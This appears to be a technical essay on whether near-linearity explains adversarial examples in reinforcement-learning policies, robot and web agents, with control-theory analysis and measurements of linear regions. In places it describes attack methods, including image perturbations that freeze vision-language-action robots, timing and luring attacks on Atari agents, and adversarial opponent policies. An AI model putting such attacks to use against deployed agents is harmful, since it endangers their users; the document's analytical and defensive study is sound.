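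The attacks on robots and web agents all use gradients of image inputs, so the derivation applies to them without labels, and the inputs have very many dimensions. The premise about shared components is less secure. OpenVLA processes images with vision transformers, which use attention to combine information from different parts of an image. Attention computes a weight for each part from the image and multiplies it by other values computed from the same image, so these models, unlike ReLU policies, are not piecewise linear. They could still be nearly linear over the distance of an attack, but their design does not guarantee it.

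The success of the attacks doesn't show near-linearity either, because they take many steps and recompute the gradient each time. One of Wang and colleagues' results suggests a limit to the near-linearity. A perturbation designed for one instruction froze the robots only 2.5% to 20.1% of the time when tested with another. In a model that was linear in the image and the instruction together, the gradient for the image would be the same for every instruction, so one perturbation should work about equally well for all of them. The model may still respond almost linearly to the image when the instruction is fixed.

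The effect of a small change in the scores depends on how the model expresses its actions. OpenVLA picks each part of a movement from a fixed list, and the web agents pick a labelled item on the page, so a small shift can reverse a close choice in either case. π₀ produces continuous movements, so a slightly different output is only a slightly different movement. Wang and colleagues' attack on π₀ avoided this difficulty by targeting the signal that ends a movement, which is a choice between alternatives. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes computer-use agents that output the screen coordinates of the next click. For these agents, a small shift matters only if it moves the click off the intended button. Han and colleagues did not test such agents.

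These results are also only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, because vision-language-action models learn mainly from large collections of recorded robot movements, not from reward. The attacks on them show that the vulnerability extends from models that predict labels to models that choose actions, but the direct evidence on policies trained by reward comes mostly from games and simulated control.

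### Instructions in words

The derivation fails for the text that these agents read because it assumes that an attacker can move every input value up or down by a tiny amount, independently of the others. A model converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers, but an attacker who can only edit the text must choose from the lists that belong to actual words. The attacker can replace "scale" with "weighing machine", for example, but cannot make a tenth of that change.

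High dimension does not help the attacker in the same way either. Thousands of numbers may represent a ten-word instruction, but the attacker has only ten words to replace, and a person can see every replacement. The attacker therefore cannot combine thousands of invisible changes, as the linearity account requires.

Gradients can still suggest which word to replace. Wang and colleagues used them to find instructions that kept the robot moving despite a perturbed image, so that they could strengthen the image against those instructions. For each instruction, they found the word with the most influence, tried a synonym, and kept it only if it did not make the model more likely to freeze. They had to test each replacement on the model. After several rounds, the instructions no longer made sense. For example, "put the bowl on the scale" became "put the bowl on the see cable car". Text attacks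 on agents can succeed, but the linear argument for image attacks does not explain why.

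## The case that sequential decisions add causes of their own

A policy's mistakes affect the states it faces later, so an attack on it can do harm in ways that an attack on a classifier cannot. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) objected that the attack of Huang and colleagues perturbs every frame independently, as if the agent were a classifier. On this view, how much return a policy loses depends not only on its sensitivity at one step but also on how the rest of the system responds to the wrong action.

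### A controller with a single input

Suppose an agent has to keep a quantity x at zero, such as the tilt of a pole. Left alone, x grows by 10% at each step. The agent observes x with an error δ, which an attacker chooses between −ε and ε, and takes the action u = −k(x + δ). The next value is

x′ = 1.1x + u = (1.1 − k)x − kδ.

The slope k is the policy's entire sensitivity, because an error of ε changes the action by kε. At each step a share |1.1 − k| of the old deviation remains, and the attacker adds at most kε. If that share is below 1, the deviation can never settle above

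kε / (1 − |1.1 − k|).

| Slope k | Largest change in the action at one step | Share of the deviation that remains | Worst lasting deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.11ε | 99% | 11ε |
| 0.2 | 0.2ε | 90% | 2ε |
| 1.1 | 1.1ε | 0% | 1.1ε |
| 2 | 2ε | 90%, with the sign reversed | 20ε |

The policy with slope 0.11 reacts about half as strongly as the one with slope 0.2, yet the attacker can push it more than five times as far from zero. It corrects so weakly that old errors hardly fade. The damage takes time to appear. Under a constant attack that starts at x = 0, the steeper policy is further off for the first 15 steps, and the gentler one from the 16th step on. A test that looked only at single steps would rank the two policies the wrong way round. (A very steep policy is fragile too, because it overshoots.)

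The ranking depends on the system being unstable. If x shrank by 10% a step on its own, the worst deviations would be 0.52ε for slope 0.11 and 0.67ε for slope 0.2, so the gentler policy would be safer. Flattening a policy protects a system that settles by itself but can endanger one that needs constant correction, such as a walking robot.

Errors can add up over time even with only one input, where nothing can add up over dimensions. Against a slope of 0.11, an attacker who always shifts the observation the same way produces a deviation of 11ε, 14 times the 0.78ε that random shifts of ±ε typically produce. The arithmetic is the same as for aligned and random changes to pixels, with time steps in place of pixels.

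Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, measured a system's gain with a sum of this kind, which adds the absolute sizes of its responses over all inputs and all later steps. They used robust control theory to show that a system that is stable on its own stays bounded under attack if the policy's gain times the system's gain is below 1. For x′ = 0.9x + u, the system's gain is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the guarantee covers slopes below 0.1. This is very conservative, since the loop is stable for any slope between 0 and 1.9. For a network that balances a pole on a cart, they also constructed attacks that exhaustive random simulation had missed.

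### Optimal linear controllers can be fragile

Control engineers studied fragile feedback loops decades before neural policies existed. In their standard linear-quadratic (LQ) problem, the system is linear and the goal is to minimize a weighted sum of the squared state and squared action over time. The best policy is linear in the state. For the one-input system, its slope lies between 0.19 and 1.1, depending on the relative weights of action and state. Slopes in this range keep the worst lasting deviation to at most 2.1ε. No choice of weights makes the fragile slope of 0.11 optimal.

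LQ controllers have a general guarantee of this sort, which Safonov and Athans extended to systems with several inputs. The controller has a gain margin of 6 decibels and a phase margin of 60 degrees. Roughly, its response can be off by a factor of two in strength, or late by a sixth of a cycle, without making the system unstable.

Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators*, asked whether any such guarantee survives when the controller has only noisy measurements and must estimate the state with a Kalman filter. His whole abstract reads "There are none." Doyle proved it with a system of two state variables and one measurement. The controller is optimal for the average noise, but the loop becomes unstable if the response is stronger than designed by a factor of

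1 + 1/(df), with d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q),

where σ is the strength of the noise and q is the weight of the state in the cost. With σ = q = 1, an error of 6% is enough, and larger values shrink the margin towards nothing.

A system with a small margin tolerates little error in the strength of its response. This is a different weakness from sensitivity to false observations, but the two are related. In the one-input system, slope 0.11 becomes unstable if the response is just 10% weaker, and old errors fade so slowly because the system is this close to instability. Doyle's example has no network and very few inputs, so a feedback loop can be extremely fragile without a network or many inputs.

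*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) adds an explicit adversary to the LQ problem. It proves that, when the controller observes the state exactly, the best policy against an adversary with a limited budget is an H-infinity controller, which engineers design to limit the worst amplification of disturbances. The loss in ordinary performance is small if the controller can steer every part of the state well, and large if disturbances strongly drive some part of the state even under the ordinary LQ controller. A lower bound on this loss grows with the square of η, a number that measures how far disturbances build up. In the one-input system, η is 5.3 for slope 0.2 and 1 for slope 1.1.

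*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023) extends the analysis to controllers that must estimate the state, and reports that the robust controller can outperform the ordinary one when the model of the system contains linearization errors. In both works, how much performance is lost by making a controller robust depends on the system it controls.

### A decision process with false observations

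*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which covers games and robots, most of which are nonlinear. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities p(s′|s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. The state-adversarial version adds a set B(s) of observations that an attacker may substitute for the true state s. The agent chooses its action based on the false state ŝ, but the reward and the next state still depend on the true one.

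For a fixed policy π, let V(s) be the expected discounted return from state s under the worst attack. It satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where R is the reward and γ is the discount factor.

The term γV(s′) makes the worst perturbation depend on future rewards. Suppose γ = 0.99, and one perturbation reduces the agent's immediate reward from 1 to 0 but leads to a state worth 100, while another keeps the reward at 1 but leads to a state worth 50. The totals are 99 and 50.5, so a worst-case attacker picks the second, even though it doesn't lower the immediate reward. FGSM uses only the policy's current output, so it doesn't compare these totals.

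Zhang and colleagues proved that finding the worst attack on a fixed policy is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, in which the attacker's actions are perturbations and its reward is the agent's loss. In their 2021 paper, they alternated between training an agent and training such an attacker.

A toy problem with three states and two actions shows how much false observations can reduce a policy's value. In each state, one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing, and the rewarded action is not the same in all three states. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always acts correctly has a value of 100. If the attacker can pass off any state as any other, it can make every one of that policy's actions wrong, and the value falls to 0. A policy that ignores its observations and chooses between the two actions with equal probability has a value of 50 with or without the attack. A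 policy that always takes the same action can have a value of 100 from two of the states and 0 from the third. Under attack, no single policy is best from every state.

This policy is a table with three entries, so linearity can't explain its failure. However, the attacker can make changes of any size. The example shows the harm false information can do, but it doesn't explain why a small change should mislead a network.

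Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage. The loss of value from any state is at most α times the largest change that a permitted perturbation can make to the policy's action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, with

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × the largest reward.

For γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802. The value can never fall by more than 100, so the limit is informative only if the probabilities change by less than about 0.5%. One-step sensitivity caps the loss so loosely that two equally sensitive policies can suffer very different losses.

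### Failures with few inputs

Zhang and colleagues attacked policies for simulated robots that observe joint positions and speeds instead of pixels. They normalized the inputs and limited the max norm of the perturbation. Two of the policies below were trained with PPO and two with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which trains a policy to output one exact action instead of action probabilities.

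| Task and algorithm | Inputs | ε | Return, no attack | Return, strongest attack | Best defended policy, no attack | Best defended policy, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, DDPG | 4 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 92 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 17 | 0.05 | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Ant, DDPG | 111 | 0.2 | 1,487 | 142 | 2,186 | 2,007 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 376 | 0.075 | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

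The ordinary policies lost 80% to 91% of their return, with no upward trend from 4 inputs to 376. For a linear score with four inputs, aligned changes can have at most √4 = 2 times the effect of random ones, so accumulation over dimensions can explain very little of the pendulum's failure. The size of the perturbations and the persistence of errors probably explain more. A change of 0.3 of a normalized unit is far from invisible. The agent earns one point for each step that the pole stays up, so a return of 92 means that the pole fell after about 92 steps and the agent lost everything it would have earned later.

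The comparison between tasks is rough because the robots, algorithms and ε all differ. Dimension may still matter for Humanoid, where random perturbations did no harm.

Comparing attacks on the same policy is more informative. The attack that Zhang and colleagues call maximal action difference searches for the perturbation that changes the policy's output most. Robust Sarsa first learns the Q-values of the policy's actions by observing the policy, then searches for the perturbation that leads to the action with the lowest Q-value.

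| Task (PPO) | No attack | Random perturbation | Largest change in action | Lowest Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

On Walker2d, an attack that tried to change the action as much as possible did no more harm than random noise, while an attack that aimed for bad consequences removed 80% of the return. Both attacks targeted the same network under the same perturbation limit, so the difference came from which wrong actions they produced. The first attack may not have found the largest possible change, and on Humanoid the two attacks were about equally harmful. Still, Walker2d is the clearest case in these experiments where the size of the one-step change in action failed to predict the loss of return.

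An attacker may not always need the Q-values. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) proves that, if a policy is optimal, the perturbation that moves the action probabilities furthest from their original values, as measured by cross-entropy, also minimizes the expected Q-value. In that case, the policy's output contains the information about future rewards that the attacker needs. The Walker2d policy was evidently not close enough to optimal for this to hold.

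The defence in the first table penalizes a policy during training if its output changes anywhere within B(s). Among the PPO tasks, it worked best on Humanoid, where the defended policy lost 8% of its return, compared with 50% on Walker2d and 60% on Hopper. Humanoid's many inputs evidently did not prevent the policy from becoming robust. These figures are from 2020, and agents such as CAR-DQN have since improved on the early defences for Atari games.

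Attacking the agent during training, as one does with classifiers, mostly failed as a defense. A Hopper policy that faced attacks on half of its training steps scored 174 even without attacks after training. This is probably because an agent under attack gathers its experience in the states its mistakes lead to.

### When an attack does most harm

In an experiment by Kos and Song, the timing of perturbations mattered more than it would if sensitivity at each step determined the loss. They attacked an A3C policy for Pong using FGSM at ε = 0.001. Perturbing every tenth frame, about 125 times per episode, had little effect. They then perturbed only frames where the agent's estimate of future reward was above a threshold, reasoning that the agent was about to score. This did far more damage with about 120 perturbations per episode.

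They also found that computing a perturbation only every tenth frame, and reusing it on the frames in between, was as effective as computing a new one for every frame. This result fits the linearity account, which implies that nearby frames have similar gradients.

Lin and colleagues attacked A3C and DQN agents only at steps where the difference between the highest and lowest action probabilities exceeded a threshold. They used this difference to measure how strongly the agent preferred its best action to its worst. For DQN, they first converted the Q-values into probabilities. Each perturbation had a max-norm limit of 0.007 and pushed the agent towards its least preferred action. In one game of Pong, a perturbation at step 84, when the ball was close to the paddle, changed the agent's action from "up" to "down" and made it miss. A perturbation at step 25, when the ball was far away, did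 not reduce its reward. Across five Atari games, attacking an average of 25% of the steps reduced the return as much as attacking every step.

According to the linear formula, attacks should be harder at these moments because the best action has a large lead over the others, but the attacks still worked.

Lin and colleagues also tried to lure agents to a chosen state. They used one network to predict future frames and searched for a sequence of actions that would lead to the target. They then perturbed each frame so that the agent took the next action in the plan, and replanned after every step. In three of the five games, this attack succeeded more than 70% of the time for targets fewer than 40 steps away. They attributed its lower success in Seaquest and Chopper Command to randomly moving enemies, which made future frames hard to predict.

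### Opponents that defeat an agent without a perturbation

An attacker can also exploit a policy without altering its inputs. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained attackers to play against simulated humanoid robots. The victims had learned by playing against copies of each other for at least 680 million steps. The attackers trained for only 20 million steps, and could observe the victims' actions but not their weights.

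In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker never stands up and instead falls to the ground in a contorted position, yet the runner fails to reach the line 86% of the time, compared with 47% against a normal blocker. When Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical position, the runner beat the adversary 99% of the time. The same change made the runner worse against the normal blocker, which then won 78% of games. The adversary therefore wins by affecting what the runner observes, with little physical obstruction.

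Strange behavior alone wasn't enough to beat the runner, since opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of these games. Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but a new adversary trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first had originally, this time by tripping it.

This case is at the edge of what linearity can explain, because the linearity account depends on many small changes of size ε adding up, and the opponent's joints can take any position the simulator allows. Any policy with rare weaknesses would produce the contrast between random and chosen behaviour, so the resemblance to the contrast between noise and FGSM doesn't show that linearity is the cause.

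Gleave and colleagues expected victims to be more vulnerable the more of their inputs the adversary controls, and the results of their sumo contests, described earlier, fit this expectation. The adversary controls 15 inputs when the wrestlers are ant-like and 24 when they are humanoid. But for a linear score with weights of equal size, that difference increases the advantage of aligned changes over random ones only from 3.9 to 4.9, about a quarter. That seems too little to explain why the adversary did so much worse against the ants. Against the humanoids, the adversary's success also ranged from 45% to 88% depending on the victim, although all of them had the same inputs.

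### The linearity account's reply

A defender of the linearity account can accept all of this and still argue that the dynamics only amplify an error that starts in the network's response to a perturbation. The bound on lost value supports this argument, because a policy loses nothing if no permitted perturbation changes its action probabilities. The success of the defence that penalizes such changes also supports it. The argument is persuasive for policies that work from images. Timing explains which frames of Pong are worth attacking, but it doesn't explain why a change of 0.001 per pixel alters the action on those frames, whereas accumulation over pixels would.

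For policies with few inputs, the reply does not establish that linearity causes the harm. Any policy that controls an unstable system has to respond to what it observes. In the one-input example, x grows without any attack unless the slope exceeds 0.1. Every working controller therefore passes on some observation error, whether its response is linear or curved, so the harm can be traced to the response in either case. The original account also requires many small changes to add up, and a policy with four inputs has few to add.

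The reply can be strengthened by including errors that add up over time. If the policy and the system are both nearly linear, small errors in a consistent direction add up over steps as they do over pixels. But fragility then depends on the whole loop of policy and system, so measuring the network alone cannot establish it. For example, the same network slope of 0.11 allows a deviation of 11ε in one system and 0.52ε in another.

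Changing the loop can also help without constraining the network. *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees Within Neural Network Policies* (Donti, Roderick et al., 2020) added a final step that replaces the network's action with the nearest one guaranteed to keep the system stable. Ordinary policies trained by reinforcement learning often became unstable under disturbances, while the corrected ones stayed stable even in the worst case. But those disturbances acted on the system's motion. An attack on the observations would also corrupt the correction, because the set of safe actions depends on the agent's estimate of its state.

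## How straight trained networks are over the size of an attack

The linearity account requires a network's output to stay close to a straight line over the distance of an attack. Measurements on trained networks or proofs about typical ones can show whether it does.

### The tangent plane and the remainder

Let f be a score, such as the lead of one class or action over another. After a perturbation u it becomes

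f(x + u) = f(x) + u·∇f(x) + r(u).

The first two terms give the height of the tangent plane, the flat surface that touches f at x and has the same slope there. The remainder r(u) is the difference between f and that plane, which is always zero for a linear score. Bartlett and colleagues bound the remainder by the length of u times the largest change in the gradient within that distance of x.

For a piecewise-linear network, one can calculate the remainder exactly. The straight path from x to x + u crosses a series of linear regions. If a share s₁ of the path lies where the gradient is g₁, a share s₂ where it is g₂, and so on, then

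f(x + u) − f(x) = s₁(u·g₁) + s₂(u·g₂) + …

The tangent plane applies u·g₁ to the whole path. In the two-unit network introduced at the start, the slope gave a wrong prediction for the path from (0.53, 0.51) to (0.49, 0.55). The slope is (−1, 5) along the first quarter of that path and (2, 2) along the rest. The predicted rise is 0.24, but the actual rise is ¼ × 0.24 + ¾ × 0 = 0.06, so the remainder is −0.18.

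Someone who calls a network "nearly linear" could mean any of three things:

- **Same region.** The input and the attacked input lie in one linear region, so the remainder is exactly zero.
- **Steady gradient.** The path may cross many regions, but their gradients are so alike that the remainder is small compared with u·∇f(x).
- **Harmful direction.** The gradient at x points in a direction that makes the output worse. The remainder can be large as long as it does not cancel the damage.

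Goodfellow and colleagues calculate that the effects of many small changes to the input add up to ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. This calculation assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant over the perturbation, but FGSM can succeed even when the gradient changes, as long as it moves the input in a harmful direction.

It also matters whether one measures the scores or the loss, because the loss curves even when the scores are exactly linear. With two classes, the slope of the loss is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If an attack lowers p from 0.99 to 0.5, the loss gradient becomes fifty times as large, even if the score fell linearly.

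### Every linear piece between an image and its attacked copy

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the same-region claim in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Their method, ExactLine, works layer by layer to find every linear piece on the straight path between two inputs. Weighted sums and convolutions keep a straight path straight, so they add no breaks between pieces. A ReLU layer adds a break wherever the sum inside one of its units changes sign. If that sum is a at the start of the path and b at the end, with opposite signs, the break is a/(a − b) of the way along. Each stretch between breaks is then a straight path into the next layer, where the method repeats the calculation.

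In the two-unit example, the sum inside h₂ goes from 0.02 to −0.06, so the break comes at 0.02/0.08, a quarter of the way along. The sum inside h₁ stays at 0.04, so h₁ adds no break.

Restricting the analysis to a line makes an exact answer practical to compute. Methods that work over the whole input space can take exponential time, but in practice most units never change sign along a given line, and ExactLine often needs only seconds for a network with over 60,000 units. Exactness matters because sampling can miss narrow pieces. In a network that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions, Sotoudeh and Thakur found a stretch of "strong left" advice inside a stretch of "weak left" that their samples had missed.

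They then drew lines from test images to FGSM versions that the network classified differently, and to copies with random perturbations of the same size. They divided the number of pieces on each line by its length. For one photograph of a bird, which the network classified as a cat after the FGSM perturbation, there were 213 pieces per unit of length in the FGSM direction and 129 in a random direction.

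| Training | Density along FGSM ÷ density along random, MNIST | The same, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.36 | 1.78 |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 1.22 | 1.84 |
| DiffAI | 0.98 | 1.67 |

(The figures are medians over the tested images. DiffAI trains a network using provable limits on how far a perturbation can move its output.)

For the networks tested, these counts refute the same-region claim and the assumption of "surprisingly large pieces" that Huang and colleagues carried over to policies. Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that adversarial examples are associated with unusually nonlinear directions. But we should expect more pieces in any direction that moves the output a long way, because such a perturbation probably also moves the sums inside the network a long way and pushes more of them past zero. An increase of 1.36 times as many pieces is also small compared with the 28-fold advantage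 of aligned over random changes in a linear score with 784 inputs.

Sotoudeh and Thakur themselves say that the same-region assumption is stronger than necessary for the linearity account, since a reasonably constant gradient would be enough. Goodfellow and colleagues argued from an approximation to the loss and never required the two images to share a region.

### How much the gradient changes on the way

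To test whether the gradient stays steady, Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at each image with the gradient on each piece of the line from the image to its attacked copy, giving longer pieces more weight. The difference averaged more than 250% of the size of the gradient itself. They took this as further evidence that the tangent plane is a poor approximation, and concluded that they had falsified the account's fundamental assumption.

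This is the strongest measurement against the linearity account, but it doesn't show how far the output departs from the tangent plane. Only the part of the gradient along the attack affects the output. Suppose the gradient for an image with 3,072 inputs has entries of equal size, and then changes by 2.5 times its own length in a random direction. The slope along the FGSM direction would typically change by 2.5/√3,072, or about 4.5%. The changes in a trained network are probably not random, and they could well reduce the slope along the attack, but the size of the error in the whole gradient doesn't show whether they do.

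Sotoudeh and Thakur describe the gradient at the image as the one FGSM uses, which is normally the gradient of the loss. If they measured the loss throughout, some of the error comes from converting scores into probabilities. Even if the score were perfectly linear, a fiftyfold increase in the length of the gradient, as in the two-class example, would count as an error of 4,900%. An average over images is also sensitive to a few images where the starting gradient is close to zero. The ratio of the actual change in the score to the change the tangent plane predicts would avoid these problems.

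Another of their experiments suggests that a path can cross thousands of pieces without its slope being erratic. Integrated gradients estimates how much each pixel contributed to a classification by averaging the gradient along the line from a black image to the photograph. On three CIFAR-10 networks, these lines had on average about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces. Sampling the gradient at an average of about 137, 150 and 269 evenly spaced points was enough to come within 5% of the exact result, excluding images that needed more than 1,000 points. Most pieces could therefore go unsampled. But FGSM uses only the gradient at one end of a line, which can be unrepresentative even when the estimated average is accurate.

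None of this contradicts the harmful-direction claim. The experiment used only images on which FGSM had succeeded, so the first gradient led to a wrong answer in every case. Because the images were selected this way, the experiment doesn't measure how often the first gradient leads to a wrong answer in general.

Differences in step size may explain part of the conflict with other work. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average size of the loss gradient predicted most of the damage from perturbations of 0.5% of the pixel range. The step that turned the bird into a cat was 3%. If that is also a share of the pixel range, it is six times as large. A network can be close to its tangent plane after the smaller step but well away from it after the larger one.

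Networks trained to resist attacks often had fewer pieces than ordinary networks. Along FGSM directions, the median ratio of pieces in ordinary networks to pieces in DiffAI networks was 3.05 on MNIST and 3.37 on CIFAR-10, and for a quarter of the CIFAR-10 lines the ratio was about five or more. Networks trained on PGD attacks had fewer pieces than ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, where the ratio was 1.48, but more on MNIST, where it was 0.88.

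The DiffAI networks are robust and more linear, which is clearly the opposite of what one would expect if being too linear made networks vulnerable. Sotoudeh and Thakur left open whether having fewer linear pieces makes a network robust, robustness reduces the number of pieces, or some other factor affects both. Counting pieces cannot settle this, but training that penalises curvature can help.

### Random networks that cross many regions and stay nearly linear

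Theorists have proved that networks with random weights can have both a steady gradient and many linear regions. The weights in these proofs are usually drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance of 1 divided by the number of inputs to the layer. Suppose the network has n inputs, each of typical size 1, so that the input has length √n. The output and the length of the gradient are then both of order 1, whatever n is. If the gradient stays steady, a step of order 1 in length can reverse the sign of the output.

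That step is of order 1/√n relative to the input. Ignoring constants, this is 3.6% of the input's length for an MNIST digit and 0.26% for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. This is essentially the smallest perturbation one could hope for, since even a random linear score requires one of that order.

The earliest of these theorems, from *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020), covers ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Close to a typical input, too few units switch off for the gradient to shrink to nothing. An attacker who keeps following the gradient downhill therefore makes the output cross zero within a distance of roughly 1/√n of the input's length, up to logarithmic factors. The attacker recomputes the gradient continuously, so the proof works even if the gradient turns along the way. Because the theorem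 does not prove that the gradient is steady, it is closer to the harmful-direction claim, applied at every point, than to near-linearity.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example for random networks with a single hidden layer, including ReLU networks with many more units than inputs. The function can be very complicated over distances comparable to the length of the input, but the gradient hardly changes over the much shorter distance of an attack. In ReLU networks, the gradient also jumps at a microscopic scale whenever a unit switches on or off.

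A rough calculation shows how the gradient can jump many times along a path and still change little overall. In a network with 784 inputs and 10,000 ReLU units, the sum inside each unit has a typical size of 1, and a step of length 1 changes it by about 1/28. Only the roughly 1% of units whose sums were already close to zero switch on or off, so the path crosses more than a hundred linear regions. But the gradient combines the contributions of about 5,000 active units, and replacing a hundred or so of them changes it by only about 15% of its length. The effect on the output is even smaller than this suggests, because a unit contributes almost nothing to the output near the point where it switches. The steady-gradient claim is therefore true in such a network even though the same-region claim is false.

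Bubeck and colleagues regard their theorems as theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis. They add that, for ReLU networks, a single direction that doesn't depend on the input would work as well as the gradient. We would expect this of a nearly linear function, since a linear function has the same gradient everywhere.

Bartlett and colleagues extended the result to deeper ReLU networks by bounding the effect of the switches in each layer separately and adding up the bounds. The constant in front of their 1/√n grows exponentially with depth. Their proof also assumes that the narrowest layer has at least (Cℓ log d)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d is the width of the widest layer and C is a constant. No real network is nearly this wide for any C of 1 or more. The requirement probably reflects the method of proof more than the behaviour of networks,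 but it means the theorem describes a trend and gives no figure for any particular network.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a similar result for random convolutional networks of fixed depth, whose layers must not widen too much from one to the next. Their argument shows how steady the gradient has to be. Suppose the output is at most a, and the gradient at the input has length at least C. Suppose also that the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Going downhill over that distance, the slope is always at least 2C/3, so the output falls by at least

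(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3,

which is more than a, and its sign flips. The gradient can thus be off by a third without saving the network. An error of 250% is far outside this margin, so if Sotoudeh and Thakur's figure is a fair measure, their trained networks don't satisfy the condition. The proof covers smooth units, including smooth versions of the ReLU, but not the ReLU itself, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that a similar argument would work there.

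Random networks could have errors near most inputs without being nearly linear. Montanari and Wu point out that in high dimensions, for some distributions of inputs, most inputs lie close to any boundary that leaves a fair share of them on each side, whatever its shape. This explains why most inputs have an error nearby, but not why a single gradient step finds it, which near-linearity does explain.

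### What training might change

None of these proofs applies directly to a trained network. Training makes the weights depend on one another, so the cancellations that keep the gradient steady may no longer occur.

Montanari and Wu cite one theorem about trained networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. It proves that such a network is vulnerable if it classifies every training example correctly by the end of training and there are at most √n training examples. For CIFAR-10 images, √n is about 55, so the theorem doesn't cover a network trained on the full training set of 50,000. The theorem also doesn't establish that the gradient is steady.

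Daniely and Schacham also attacked networks with two to eight layers, trained to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. They scaled each image to a length of 28, the square root of 784, so that the theory would predict an error at a distance of order 1. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an error within a few units. The trained networks were about as easy to attack as the formula for random networks suggests. But gradient descent can follow a curve, so these distances could occur even if the gradient turns considerably along the way.

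The harmful-direction claim can also fail for trained networks. Bubeck and colleagues note that adversarial training can produce networks that are somewhat robust to one-step attacks but still fail against attacks that take several steps. In those cases, an input that causes an error lies within the attack's size limit, but the gradient at the starting point doesn't lead to it.

### Linear regions along a robot's path

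Cohan and colleagues counted linear regions in policies trained by reinforcement learning. They used PPO to train 18 ReLU network architectures, with 32 to 192 hidden units in one to four layers, on four simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Walker, Ant and Swimmer). They trained each policy for two million time steps and repeated every experiment with five random seeds.

They expected the regions to become smaller where the robot spends its time, because smaller regions allow finer control. To check, they joined the successive states of an episode with straight lines and counted every crossing between regions, unit by unit and layer by layer, much as ExactLine does. They recorded one path from the fully trained policy and measured how earlier versions of the network divided that same path. On HalfCheetah, the number of crossings rose gradually, by only about 50%, during training.

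Cohan and colleagues also counted crossings along the path that each version of the policy took itself. The number of crossings again rose before levelling off, but the paths became longer as the robots learned to move, and the number of crossings per unit of length fell. This density depended mainly on the number of units, and depth increased it slightly further. They concluded that the complexity of a trained policy does not come mainly from a finer division of the states it visits.

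This is mildly encouraging for the linearity account. According to the theorems, a random network is nearly linear over short distances, and training did not break these policies into vastly more pieces than they started with. But if training makes the weights larger, the slope can change much more over the same number of crossings, and counting crossings would not reveal this.

The experiment also measured the wrong directions for judging attacks. The lines between successive states follow the robot's own movement, in which joint positions and speeds change together in physically linked ways. An observation attack can combine values that never occur together, and Sotoudeh and Thakur's results show that the density of regions can depend on the direction. The distance between successive states also has no fixed relation to an attacker's ε. These robots have few inputs compared with an Atari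 screen, so an attacker would have far fewer small changes to add up even if the network were perfectly straight.

### Curvature in Atari policies

*Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) came closer to measuring straightness in the direction of an attack. It used the same loss as Huang and colleagues, −log p₁, to detect attacked frames in Atari games.

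Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's simpler detector adds a little random noise to a frame and records the change in the loss. If the first-order approximation were accurate, these changes would average zero on every frame, because the noise would be as likely to raise the loss as to lower it. Ordinary and attacked frames might then differ in the spread of the changes, but not in their average. In practice, the averages for the two kinds of frame were reasonably well separated, and Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen inferred that the approximation does not hold for these policies.

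The main detector calculates the remainder itself. It takes a step η along the sign of the loss gradient and computes

J(s + η) − J(s) − η·∇J(s),

which requires one gradient and two evaluations of the policy. During an unattacked game it records the average and the spread of this quantity, and afterwards it flags any frame that falls too far from the average. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested it against six attacks, including FGSM, and report that it remained effective against attacks designed to evade it.

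They attribute its success to a difference in curvature. An attack searches near one frame for a point where some other action has a low loss. It is unlikely to stop where the loss curves sharply downwards, because a tiny further step could lower the loss a lot. Training fits the policy to all the frames it meets, so no such search takes place around an ordinary frame. They therefore expect larger negative curvature at ordinary frames than at attacked ones.

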